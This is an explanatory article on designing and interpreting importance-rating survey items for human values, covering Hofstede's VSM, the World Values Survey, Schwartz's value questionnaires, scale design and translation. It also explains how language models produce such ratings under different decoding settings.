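# Rating-scale survey questions for measuring the values of people and language models

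## What an importance rating is

Surveys of values usually name things that people might care about, one at a time, and ask how important each one is. The respondent's answer, chosen from a short, fixed scale that runs from "very important" to "not important at all", is an importance rating. Psychologists and sociologists have collected such ratings in many countries, and since the early 2020s researchers have put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

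An example is the first item in the Values Survey Module (VSM), a questionnaire that grew out of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents read an instruction to think of "an ideal job, disregarding your present job", then rate how important it would be, in choosing that job, to "have sufficient time for your personal or home life". The answers run from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance".

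Most people who use such ratings want to compare populations. The World Values Survey (WVS), which interviews people around the world in successive waves, included an item on the importance of leisure time in its 2010–2014 wave. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021) lists 88,530 valid answers to that item. Under the conditions of use in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module*, researchers may use the VSM only to compare samples from two or more societies, and the samples should match in everything but culture. A person who fills it in alone can calculate scores, but the scores do not reveal that person's culture.

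The newer use is to describe or audit a language model by finding out which values its answers express and which population they resemble. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asked four models 101 WVS questions, in thirteen combinations of language and country, to test whether naming a country moved the answers closer to those of that country's sample. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, which repeatedly found that models answer much like people in the United States or other Western countries.

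### The parts of an item

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire and its answer options. VSM item 1 has six parts, and a researcher could change any of them without changing the others.

The stem is the text that turns a phrase into a question, here "how important would it be to you to". Items 1 to 10 share this stem, so the respondent reads it once and then goes through the list, which also includes a boss one can respect, secure employment and chances for promotion.

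The next part of the question is the object, which is the thing the respondent rates. In item 1 the object is *sufficient* time, which is not the same as a lot of time. Someone who needs an hour in the evening and someone who needs every weekend free can both rate sufficient time as very important.

The point of reference is the situation and the person that the respondent should have in mind. For item 1, respondents should consider an ideal job rather than their present one, and give their own view rather than other people's. Item 11, on keeping time free for fun, is about private life but has the same five options. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), a study that gave the VSM 2013 to language models, deliberately changed the questions to be about "the average person" instead of the respondent, to make sure that the models would answer. The changed questions measure beliefs about what the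 average person finds important, which can differ from the respondent's own values.

The remaining parts are the number of options on the scale, their labels and their direction. Item 1 has five labelled options. Between the two ends, 2 stands for "very important", 3 for "of moderate importance" and 4 for "of little importance". Option 5 means that importance is absent or nearly so, not that the opposite of importance is present. Items 21 to 24 of the same questionnaire run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with "undecided" in between. Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues (2025), in *Likert Scales*, call a format with two opposite ends bipolar and one that runs from nothing upwards unipolar. A 3 therefore means moderate importance on item 1 but neither agreement nor disagreement on item 21.

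In item 1, 1 is the highest rating, so anyone who reads a 4 as high gets the result backwards. The direction also changes within the questionnaire. A 1 means "always" on item 15, which asks how often the respondent feels nervous or tense, but "never" on item 20, which asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss.

### Values, attitudes, preferences and behaviour

Item 1 is used to rate the importance of a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs inseparable from feeling, which refer to desirable goals, serve as standards and reach beyond specific actions and situations. The last property distinguishes values from attitudes, which concern a particular action, object or situation. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends.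 According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists similarly take values to be abstract motivational goals that apply across situations and relate to one another systematically.

Time for personal life can be the subject of a question about a value, but also of questions about three other things.

| Kind of answer | A question about time for personal life | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
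| Value | How important is it to you to have sufficient time for your personal life? | The weight of a goal across situations |
| Attitude | Are you for or against a law that stops employers from messaging staff after 6 p.m.? | A verdict on one particular thing |
| Preference | Would you rather have a 35-hour week, or a 45-hour week with a fifth more pay? | An order among the options on offer |
| Report of behaviour | On how many evenings last week did you do paid work at home? | An account of what the respondent did |

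The answers can conflict without anyone being confused or dishonest. A father who rates personal time as of utmost importance may oppose the law because he likes to leave at three and catch up on messages at night. He may take the longer week because his rent has gone up, and he may have worked on four evenings out of five. None of this refutes his rating, though enough such choices over time would make us question it.

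Item 1 ties the goal to choosing a job, whereas a value in Schwartz's sense should hold across situations. It is therefore safer to say that the item measures a value in the setting of work. The words "in choosing an ideal job" also make it resemble a preference question. But it doesn't quite measure a preference, because a respondent can circle 1 for personal time without giving up pay or promotion, and can even circle 1 for all ten items.

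A rating differs from a value priority, which is how important a value is to a respondent relative to that respondent's other values. Suppose two people rate ten items on a scale where 1 is the most important. Both circle 2 for personal time, but one circles 3 for the other nine items and the other circles 1. They give personal time the same rating, but it is the first person's highest priority and the second person's lowest.

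### Order without distances

The numbers 1 to 5 on a rating scale carry less information than quantities such as length. In the standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he sorted scales by what the rules allow one to determine. A nominal scale shows only whether two things are the same, as with the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale also shows which of two things is greater. An interval scale also shows whether differences are equal, as with degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also shows whether ratios are equal, as with length.

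Importance ratings are ordinal, which means the options have a known order but unknown distances between them. "Very important" is more than "of moderate importance", but nobody has established that the step between them is as large as the step from "moderate" to "little". *Methods For Measuring Attitudes* raised this problem in 1932, before Stevens did, pointing out that nothing guarantees that "All" is as far from "Most" as "Most" is from "Many".

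Stevens classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order, so the five options of item 1 could also be numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50. If five respondents answer 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the median (the middle answer) is "very important" under either numbering. But the mean changes from 2.8 to 13, which moves it from just above "moderate importance" to below "little importance". Researchers have long disagreed about whether it is acceptable to average ordinal answers anyway.

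The missing distances are easier to picture with a common model of how such answers arise. Ferrando and colleagues describe a continuous, unobserved intensity of response, which a set of thresholds divides into the categories on the page. Suppose that the intensity with which people value personal time follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the five answers, from least to most important, would attract about 7, 24, 38, 24 and 7 per cent of respondents. If the thresholds were instead at −2, −1.5, −1 and 0, as they might be for something that almost everyone is glad to endorse, about half of the respondents would pick the top answer, 34 per cent the next one, and only 16 per cent any of the other three. People's feelings are the same in both cases, but in the second the item can no longer separate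 those who care somewhat more than average from those who care far more. Ferrando and colleagues treat evenly spaced, symmetrical thresholds as the ideal, and thresholds crowded at one end as the worst case for this kind of measurement.

Many people would call the format of item 1 a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who proposed the technique in 1932. Strictly, a Likert scale is a score that combines several items, originally by adding them. Ferrando and colleagues insist that neither a single item nor its row of answer options is a Likert scale. If a researcher wrote four statements about personal time, each with answers from 1 to 5, the sum would be a Likert score between 4 and 20. An odd word in one statement would then affect only a quarter of the score, whereas a respondent's misunderstanding of "sufficient" in item 1 would affect the whole measurement.

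### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, either across repetitions or across items meant to measure the same thing. If 100 office workers answer item 1 today and again in two weeks, and 85 of them circle the same number both times, the item is fairly reliable in this group. If only 25 do, it is hardly better than chance, since about 20 would match if everyone circled numbers at random.

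Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. An answer can be reliable without being a valid measure of someone's values. For example, a nurse on a long run of night shifts might circle 1 today and 1 again in two weeks, then move to a clinic with regular hours and circle 3. Her values may have changed, but it seems more likely that her earlier answers reflected a shortage of time, as a hungry person might rate food very highly. The instruction to disregard the present job is meant to prevent this, but respondents may not follow it. To find out whether they do, a researcher would have to compare people's ratings before and after a change in their hours.

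In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested the VSM 2013's internal consistency (whether the items that make up one score vary together) and its external validity (whether the scores agree with evidence from outside the questionnaire).

### How a language model produces a rating

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The prompt often includes a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the developer or researcher places before the user's question. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person or as a member of a population, for example as a 45-year-old teacher in Jordan. It can appear in the system prompt or in the question.

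Suppose the prompt contains item 1 and asks for a single digit. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, including the digits and words that might begin a refusal. If nearly all of the probability falls on the digits, it might be split into 30 per cent for 1, 50 for 2, 15 for 3, 4 for 4 and 1 for 5. The software that runs the model then picks one token. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable token, so the answer is always 2. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can vary between requests. Twenty requests would produce about ten 2s, six 1s, three 3s and perhaps one 4.

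Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable rating and discards the probabilities. A model that puts 51 per cent on 2 and 49 per cent on 1 gives the same answer as a model that puts 99 per cent on 2. Greedy decoding also makes consistency across repeats of the same prompt trivial, because the same prompt should return the same digit each time, even if rewording it would change the answer.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. With the invented probabilities above, this gives the following percentages:

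| Temperature | 1 (utmost) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (little or none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.7 | 68.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 36.4 | 19.9 | 10.3 | 5.1 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many recent models write out reasoning before the answer, so the probabilities of the digits depend on that reasoning, which can differ from one request to the next.

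Researchers have not settled on one procedure for getting a model's answer. Among the studies based on Hofstede's data that *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) covers in its overview, one took a single randomly sampled answer and another used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable option. These two methods can give different answers even for the same model and item. Bulté and Rigouts (2025) drew six answers by nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable tokens before the draw.

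*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) put the VSM 2013 to eight models at the maximum temperature, so that answers would vary within each simulated population as they would among people. In the table above, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of answers that call personal time of little importance or less from 5 to about 15 per cent, with the same model and question. In a human sample, that spread would come from people who differ in what they value, but here much of it comes from the temperature setting, which is a reason for caution about this method.

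## Choosing the value and wording the question

A researcher has to decide how to classify personal time before asking people to rate its importance. Hofstede's questionnaire lists it as a feature of a job. It could as easily be classified as a kind of pleasure, a duty to one's family or a form of freedom, and each would lead to a different question.

### Which values to ask about

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) dates from 2003 and recommends a values scale to the European Social Survey (ESS). It derives a widely used list of ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others and the welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, is on the list because groups hold together only if their members restrain impulses that might hurt others.

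In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided several of the ten values and added two more, face and humility, for a total of nineteen. The table shows both lists with the ESS items that now measure them, as Sommer, Dorer and colleagues report in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (2025).

| Basic value | Central goal | Refined values, and what matters to the person described |
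|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought: developing their own opinions. Action: making their own decisions |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | All sorts of new experiences |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life's pleasures |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Being very successful; recognition for achievements (two items, one value) |
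| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance: making others comply. Resources: being wealthy |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal: being safe and secure. Societal: a strong state that can defend its citizens |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | Rules: never violating them. Interpersonal: never making others angry |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Following traditions |
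| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring: helping them. Dependability: having their full confidence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern: justice for everyone. Nature: protecting the environment. Tolerance: towards all kinds of people |
| (added in 2012) | | Face: never being humiliated. Humility: being humble |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, on which neighbours have similar motives and opposites conflict. In order, they are self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Achievement lies across from benevolence because someone pursuing success has less time to help others. Two axes summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other runs from self-enhancement (one's own interests) to self-transcendence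 (the interests of others).

By 2003 researchers had found roughly this structure in samples from 67 countries. Researchers in 18 of those countries added values that seemed important locally, to check whether the list was missing anything. Schwartz's team assigned each addition to one of the ten basic values in advance, and the additions correlated with the existing items as expected. This is decent evidence that the list has no large gap, though Schwartz accepts that no test can settle the question.

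The World Values Survey (WVS), which according to IHSN started in 1981 and has covered almost 100 countries, takes a simpler approach. Its importance items cover six parts of life: family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion. Nobody claims that these six cover everything people care about, or that they form a circle.

Schwartz objects to items about particular situations because the answers change with current events. His example is a short scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who asked people to choose among goals for their country and used their choices to classify them as materialists or postmaterialists. The original scale included the goal "fighting rising prices" and classified more people as materialists in times of inflation. When other researchers replaced that goal with "creating more jobs", the scale classified more people as materialists in times of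 high unemployment. The VSM's item on secure employment may have the same weakness, since people could rate security higher in a recession even if their values haven't changed.

### Nouns, parts of life and portraits

Once researchers have chosen a value, they can name it in the question. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), published in 1992, respondents rate 56 specific values as "guiding principles in your life". Each value has a label and a short explanation, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". The explanation narrows the meaning, but respondents still have to think about an abstraction and compare it with many others.

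The WVS uses ordinary words for parts of life. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which draws on the survey's questions, gives one as "How important is family in your life?" People understand this easily, but "important in your life" can mean that something takes up much of a person's life as well as that they value it. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2013, Wave 6* (2021) puts the mean rating of work in Germany at 1.81, on a scale where 1 is very important and 4 is not at all important. Some of the 1,948 respondents presumably love their work, while others may rate it as important because they have no choice about working.

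Schwartz's other method is to describe a person and ask how similar that person is to the respondent. He developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) because people with little or no schooling had trouble with the SVS, and the ESS needed a shorter scale that a whole population could answer. One portrait for power begins "It is important to him to be rich" and continues that he wants plenty of money and expensive things. The respondent chooses one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

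Schwartz and his colleagues wrote some portraits from the definitions of the values and paraphrased others from SVS items. They made abstract items such as "pleasure" more concrete by describing doing things that give one pleasure. They simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

The direction of the comparison is also deliberate. Respondents rate how much the described person is like them, so that their attention stays on the few things in the portrait. If they were asked how much they are like that person, they might think of all the other facts about themselves, fail to find them in the portrait, and overlook a value they share with the person. Schwartz based this reasoning on earlier research on similarity judgements and suggested an experiment that reversed the question.

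The portraits helped with the groups that had struggled. Among Black South Africans and 12-year-old Ugandan girls, a few of the ten values were still hard to tell apart in the answers, but the overall structure was much clearer than with the SVS. Israeli students who completed both questionnaires gave related but not identical answers. After a correction for average ratings, the two measures of security correlated at 0.67, and the two measures of conformity at only 0.44.

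A drawback of portraits is that respondents judge how similar they are to the person described, and the researcher has to infer from this how important the value is to them. A man who would love to be rich but gave up on the idea years ago might say that the money-loving man in the portrait is not like him.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* lists several versions of the PVQ, including the original with 40 items, the 21-item version that the ESS used and a 57-item version for the nineteen refined values. The current 57-item questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has three portraits for each value. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of the cultural groups.

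### Whose life, and when

Importance also depends on whose life the respondent has in mind. Inglehart's items are about goals for the country, and Schwartz points out that these reflect personal values only indirectly. Someone might put free speech first because he is tolerant, or because he belongs to an intolerant fringe group and fears the government.

Even questions about work can have different points of reference. The VSM's questions are about an ideal job. According to a note in the questionnaire for the 2025 round of the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP, 2024), its items concern what people find important in a job in general, so that those without a job can answer too. But a retired teacher can rate flexible hours highly because she thinks jobs should have them, even though she will never need them again.

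A questionnaire can also ask the same question from two points of view. In the dataset that accompanies *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants answer 21 items from Schwartz and 24 from Hofstede, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. A participant can therefore rate personal time 1 for herself and 4 for most people in her culture.

Most value questions don't specify a time period. "In your life" could mean this year, life as a whole, or the life one hopes to have. This usually isn't a problem, since values are thought to change slowly, but interviews with refugees in 2024 showed that it can be.

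### One idea per item

An item is double-barrelled if it asks about two things but allows only one answer. The ESS used such items from its first round in 2002 to its eleventh, more than twenty years later. They were part of the Human Values Scale (HVS), a 21-item version of the PVQ in which most portraits had two sentences. One portrait describes a woman who believes that people should do what they are told and that they should follow rules even when nobody is watching. A respondent who always follows rules but hates taking orders has no correct answer. If she answers "a little like me", researchers can't tell which belief she was rating.

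Sommer and colleagues call this a common criticism of the old scale. Schwartz himself seems to have thought the problem minor, since he recommended new items that would remove "what little double-barreledness there is" (quoted in Hanson, Sommer and colleagues, 2025, *Questionnaire design of the revised Human Values Scale for cross-cultural surveys*).

A more practical reason for revising the scale was that the ESS is moving from home interviews to questionnaires that people complete themselves, online or on paper. The old scale had separate male and female versions, and the interviewer picked the right one. A paper questionnaire would have had to include both, adding pages and cost, and neither version fitted non-binary respondents. *Worldviews and the role of social values that underlie them* had already solved the same problem for an online study by rewording the PVQ-RR with "they" and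 "their".

The revised HVS has 20 items in one gender-neutral version, and each begins "It is important to this person". Only the item on tradition still has a second sentence, to explain which traditions count. The six answer options are unchanged.

| Value | Old portrait, in short | New portrait: "It is important to this person…" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (thought) | Has new ideas, is creative and does things in an original way | "to develop their own opinions" |
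| Hedonism | Takes every chance to have fun and does pleasurable things | "to enjoy life's pleasures" |
| Conformity (rules) | Thinks people should do as they are told, and follow rules even unobserved | "never to violate rules or regulations" |
| Humility | Is humble and modest, and tries not to draw attention | "to be humble" |

The revision changed the content of some items as well as their length. The self-direction item no longer mentions creativity, so a painter who takes her politics from her husband might have recognized herself in the old version but not in the new one. Some items also still combine more than one idea. For example, a respondent might want the state to defend its citizens but not want it to be strong in general. The revised questionnaire has 20 items for 19 values, so every value except achievement is measured by a single item. The PVQ-RR uses three items per value,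 so its good results do not necessarily apply to the shorter questionnaire.

### Translating the items

Before the main survey, translators tried translating the new items into German, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian to find English wording that would cause problems in translation. National teams then used TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation), in which reviewers discuss a draft translation and an adjudicator settles the wording before the team tests it. An outside company, cApStAn, checked the translations. In January 2025, the translators and adjudicators met with Schwartz to go through all 20 items.

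Notes beside the English text explain what the words should mean. For example, "humble" should suggest modest, not submissive. Translators must still translate the question itself, not the theory behind it. In an example from Hanson and colleagues, being wealthy counts towards power in Schwartz's theory, but the word "power" should not appear in the translation.

Gender was harder to translate because most of the languages have no equivalent of the singular "they". The team used the grammatical gender of the word for "person" where it found nothing better, so the French version refers to the person as *elle* regardless of the respondent's gender.

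The final versions still differ in small ways. In the Swiss questionnaire, which European Social Survey (2026) sets out beside the English source, the French and Italian introductions refer to "men and women" where the English has only "some people", which brings back the division that the revision was meant to remove. "Never to be humiliated" becomes never to lose face in French. This is natural French, but it sounds milder to many people and comes close to naming the value that the item measures. The French also changes wanting to *be* safe to wanting to *feel* safe, and it translates the answer "a little like me" as "not so much like me", a wording that the team kept from earlier rounds. Any of these differences could shift answers slightly. A researcher who found that French-speaking Swiss care less about humiliation than German speakers would first have to rule out the wording as the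 cause.

Unofficial translations can lose more. In a Czech version of the *Values Survey Module 2013* in a university thesis, item 1 is about having enough time for "your private life", without the words "or home". The omission may change nothing for someone living alone, but a parent might not think of an evening spent bathing the children as private life.

### Pretesting, and the word "now"

In a cognitive interview, people answer draft questions and explain how they understood them. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey that planned to use the new HVS in 2025, commissioned 21 such interviews in July and August 2024. The interviews were held in Arabic, German and Russian, with participants aged 18 to 66. Five participants had no migration background, five had one, six were refugees from Ukraine and five were refugees from other countries.

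Most of them understood the items as intended. Some non-native speakers who had chosen German found "humiliated" difficult. The panel had added small pictures to the items, partly to help such readers, but 15 of the 21 relied mainly on the text.

Several of the Ukrainians said that the war and their flight had changed them, and asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. Defining the words in the questions would not have solved this problem. It came up in questions about security, pleasure and making one's own decisions. One participant said that traditions did not matter at the moment because they were living in a foreign culture. Some were also unsure which country was meant when a question referred to a strong state.

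Sommer and colleagues responded by adding the word "now" to the introduction, which asks how much each person "is or is not like you now". They also added a note for translators specifying that "the state" means the state of the country where the respondent lives. The ESS adopted both changes for all its respondents, not only those who had fled a war.

Adding "now" removes the ambiguity, but it also encourages people to answer based on their current situation, while Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations. The participant who had put traditions aside for the moment can now truthfully answer that the traditional person is not like her, and her low score will look the same as that of someone who never cared about traditions. Without "now", some refugees would have described their present selves and others their past selves, and nobody would have known which, so adding the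 word was probably the better choice. A sample of 21 can reveal that a question is unclear, but it is too small to estimate reliably how many people in a whole population would misunderstand it.

### A break in the series

The new wording ended a series of scores that began in 2002. Sommer and colleagues warn against comparing old and new scores directly. They expect the order of importance of the values to stay much the same within and across countries, but say nobody can confirm this until the data are in. A pilot of the whole questionnaire in Bulgaria and Ireland had raised no major concerns, but it could not show whether a country's hedonism score would have been the same with the old items.

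The twelfth round does let researchers compare interviews with self-completion. According to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), interviewers in the United Kingdom visit half of the sample, and the other half complete the questionnaire online or on paper, with a target of 1,113 responses from each half. By the end of January the response rate was 28 per cent for the interviews and 39 per cent for self-completion. Differences between the halves' answers could come from the change of method or from differences in who takes part. To isolate the effect of the new wording, researchers would also need answers to the old items.

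Fieldwork in Britain was due to end in March 2026, and no results from the new values items seem to have appeared by the autumn. Studies of language models still use the older data. For instance, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) takes its human respondents from the eleventh round, which used 21 two-sentence portraits. Anyone who compares a model's answers to the new items with data from that round would be comparing answers to different questions.

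### A question about life balance

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much people value a balance between work and the rest of life, and drafts this:

*How important are a healthy work–life balance and time with your family to you, compared with your career?*

The question's first fault is that it asks about both balance and family time. A single man who keeps his weekends free for mountaineering cares about balance but has no family at home to spend time with. The researcher should ask about family time in a separate item or leave it out.

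"Compared with your career" is unclear as well. Someone who values both balance and her career highly might answer "very important", because balance matters a lot to her, or "of moderate importance", because it matters no more than her career does. Separate items on balance and career would let the researcher calculate the difference.

The label also encourages respondents to approve before they have thought about what it involves, because hardly anyone wants an unhealthy imbalance. Schwartz cites studies from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to how important they said values were. That is reassuring about his own items, which name goals that people weigh differently, but it doesn't justify a label that makes one answer sound better. "Balance" also leaves unclear whether someone wants more work or less, since a woman with twelve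 hours of paid work a week may want more.

A repaired version might read:

*How important is it to you now to have enough time for things other than paid work?*

As a portrait it would be "It is important to this person to have enough time for things other than paid work." Both versions name one goal and let the respondent decide what the time is for. However, the woman with twelve hours can no longer express her wish for more work, which would need a second item. In a cognitive interview, the researcher should ask what people counted as "things other than paid work". A daughter who nurses her father every night has plenty of time outside her job but none to herself, and if she reads the item literally, it won't measure how much she values time to herself.

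Existing questionnaires classify such an item differently. Hofstede counts item 1 of the VSM towards individualism, a dimension for comparing national cultures, reasoning that people who want time of their own want independence from their employer. The WVS asks only about leisure time. According to an overview by GESIS, a German research institute, the International Social Survey Programme added leisure time to its list of work values in 2015 and has a separate block of questions on work–life balance. Its 2025 questionnaire includes choosing one's hours and working remotely, both of which might help with balance.

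Neither Schwartz's list of ten values nor his list of nineteen includes balance. The nearest of the new HVS items are enjoying life's pleasures, making one's own decisions about one's life and helping people one is close to, and none mentions time. This makes sense if time is a means to other ends. One man may want his evenings free to build up a business, and another to look after his mother. Both could circle 1 on Hofstede's item and so count as equally individualist, even though the first is pursuing achievement and the second benevolence, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

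## Choosing a response scale or a ranking

After wording the question, the researcher must decide what kind of answer to ask for. Most researchers ask for a rating and then choose the number, labels and order of the options. Others make respondents choose between values by ranking or sorting them.

### Four scales in use

The questionnaires in this field use quite different scales.

| Questionnaire | Options | From highest to lowest | Middle option |
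|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 4 | Very important, rather important, not very important, not at all important | None |
| VSM | 5 | Of utmost importance, very important, of moderate importance, of little importance, of very little or no importance | Moderate importance |
| PVQ and HVS | 6 | "Like me" in four degrees (very much, unqualified, somewhat, a little), then "not like me" and "not like me at all" | None |
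| SVS | 9 | 7 (of supreme importance), 6 (very important), 5, 4, 3 (important), 2, 1, 0 (not important), −1 (opposed to my values) | 3 (important) |

The SVS scale is lopsided, with seven steps above "not important" and only one below, partly because people make most of their distinctions near the top. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*, cite earlier research in which people's ratings generally ran from somewhat to very important. A symmetrical scale with four degrees of opposition would leave most of those four unused. The single step below "not important" is still useful because it distinguishes someone who thinks that power over others is harmful from someone who is indifferent to it.

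Respondents to the SVS also rate values in a set order. They first choose and rate their most important value. Next, they give −1 to the value they most oppose or, if they oppose none, 0 or 1 to their least important value. They then rate the rest, having already used both ends of the scale.

The SVS codes "important" as 3, "very important" as 6 and "of supreme importance" as 7. Anyone who averages the answers therefore assumes that the step from "important" to "very important" is three times as large as the step from "very important" to "of supreme importance."

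The PVQ scale is lopsided too, though less visibly. Four of its six answers express some degree of likeness and only two express none.

### How many points

In the threshold model from the first section, most of the gain from adding options comes from the first few. If the intensity with which people hold a value is normally distributed and equal numbers of people choose each option, the correlation between intensity and answer is 0.80 with two options, 0.89 with three, 0.93 with four, 0.94 with five, 0.95 with six and 0.97 with nine.

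Where the thresholds lie can matter more than how many there are. In the first section's example of a value that almost everyone endorses, half of the respondents picked the top of five options. The correlation in that example is only 0.86, lower than for a three-point scale whose options are equally popular.

These figures assume that everyone picks the right option, which gets harder as the number of options grows. In a 2000 study, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. The scales with two, three and four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and discrimination. Results improved up to about seven points, and consistency over time tended to fall beyond ten. This counts against the WVS's four-point scale, though an interviewer can read out four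 options more easily than seven. Extra points may also help less when measuring values, because people are less likely to be lukewarm about their family than about a restaurant.

### Labels, midpoints and order

The VSM and the PVQ label every option, whereas the SVS leaves four of its nine unlabelled. A respondent who circles 5 on the SVS has to guess what lies between "important" and "very important". Labels reduce this guessing, but they also change the answers. When Bert Weijters and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,207 online respondents to eight formats in 2010, those who saw labels on every option chose the extremes less often and agreed more with the statements. Researchers should therefore not compare average ratings from a fully labelled scale with averages from one that labels only the ends.

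The effect of a midpoint depends on the kind of scale. On a scale from agreement to disagreement, a midpoint lets people avoid taking a side. In their many experiments on question wording in American surveys in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering a midpoint typically raised the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, but hardly changed the balance between the two sides. On an importance scale, removing the midpoint would only force someone who finds personal time moderately important to give a rating that is too high or too low.

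A "don't know" option can also attract people who would rather not think about the question. GESIS lists it as an additional answer for the HVS, while the VSM does not offer it. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported on nine experiments in which offering a no-opinion answer did not improve data quality and appealed most to people with less education. Most adults can say how much they care about free time, so a question about it loses little by omitting the option. The option makes more sense for items that some respondents may never have thought about, such as how important it is to have a boss who consults them.

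The order of the options affects answers because people reading a list tend to settle on an early option that fits. In experiments on self-rated health, people described their health as better when "excellent" came first than when "poor" did. The WVS, the VSM and the PVQ all list the high end first. This probably raises already high ratings a little, and a researcher can measure this effect by reversing the scale for a random half of the sample. Format also changes language models' answers, sometimes more than it changes people's.

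### When everything is important

The greatest weakness of importance ratings is that most of the values on the list are good things. Suppose a respondent rates five features of a job on a scale where 5 is the highest:

| Feature | Rating | Possible ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Time for personal life | 5 | 2 |
| Secure employment | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting work | 5 | 4 |
| Chances for promotion | 4 | 5 |
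| Pleasant colleagues | 5 | 3 |

Five features form ten pairs. The ratings show which feature matters more to her in only the four pairs that include promotion. The other six are ties. Of the 120 possible orders of the five features, 24 fit these ratings equally well, and personal time comes first in six of them. The ranking narrows the 24 to one. Unlike the ratings, it would help to predict what she does when a secure job leaves her no free evenings.

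The ranking also doesn't show how much she cares about each feature. Her ratings show that she cares a lot about promotion, even though she ranks it last. Someone who rated the same features 2, 2, 2, 1 and 2 could produce the same ranking while caring much less about all of them.

Ties are common in real data. Lee and colleagues had 202 members of an online panel in Western Australia complete the SVS. Eight of the ten basic values had an average rating above the middle of the scale, and four (universalism, security, self-direction and conformity) had the same average to two decimal places, 4.36.

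High ratings also distort the correlations between values. If some people rate everything higher than others do, those who rate obedience high will tend to rate independence high as well, and the two will correlate positively even if they conflict. Subtracting each respondent's mean rating from their ratings, known as centring, removes much of this effect but leaves ties in place. In the example above, every 5 becomes 0.2 and the 4 becomes −0.8.

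### Ways to make people choose

The most direct remedy is to ask for a ranking, as the psychologist Milton Rokeach did in his Value Survey in the late 1960s. Respondents rank 18 goals, such as freedom and family security, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. They then do the same with 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest or ambitious.

Ranking eighteen values is hard work. They form 153 pairs, and even an efficient sorter needs about 53 comparisons to put them in order. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working paper from the early 1980s, cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating. The extra precision of a ranking also depends on the respondent's effort. A tired respondent may think about the top three and the bottom two, and place the rest almost at random.

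A less demanding remedy is to have respondents pick the most and least important value from the list before rating all of them. In two mail experiments with samples of the general population, this produced more varied ratings and fewer at the top of the scale than rating alone, and it strengthened the relations between values and other variables. Related experiments found similar benefits for lists of 9 and 18 values, and for scales from 1 to 10 and from 0 to 100, so adding scale points does not solve the problem by itself. Asking people to rank the whole list before rating it was less dependable, since in one comparison it helped university students but not their parents. Picking two values adds little work, so this is the easiest improvement to recommend, although respondents can still give most of the list the same rating afterwards.

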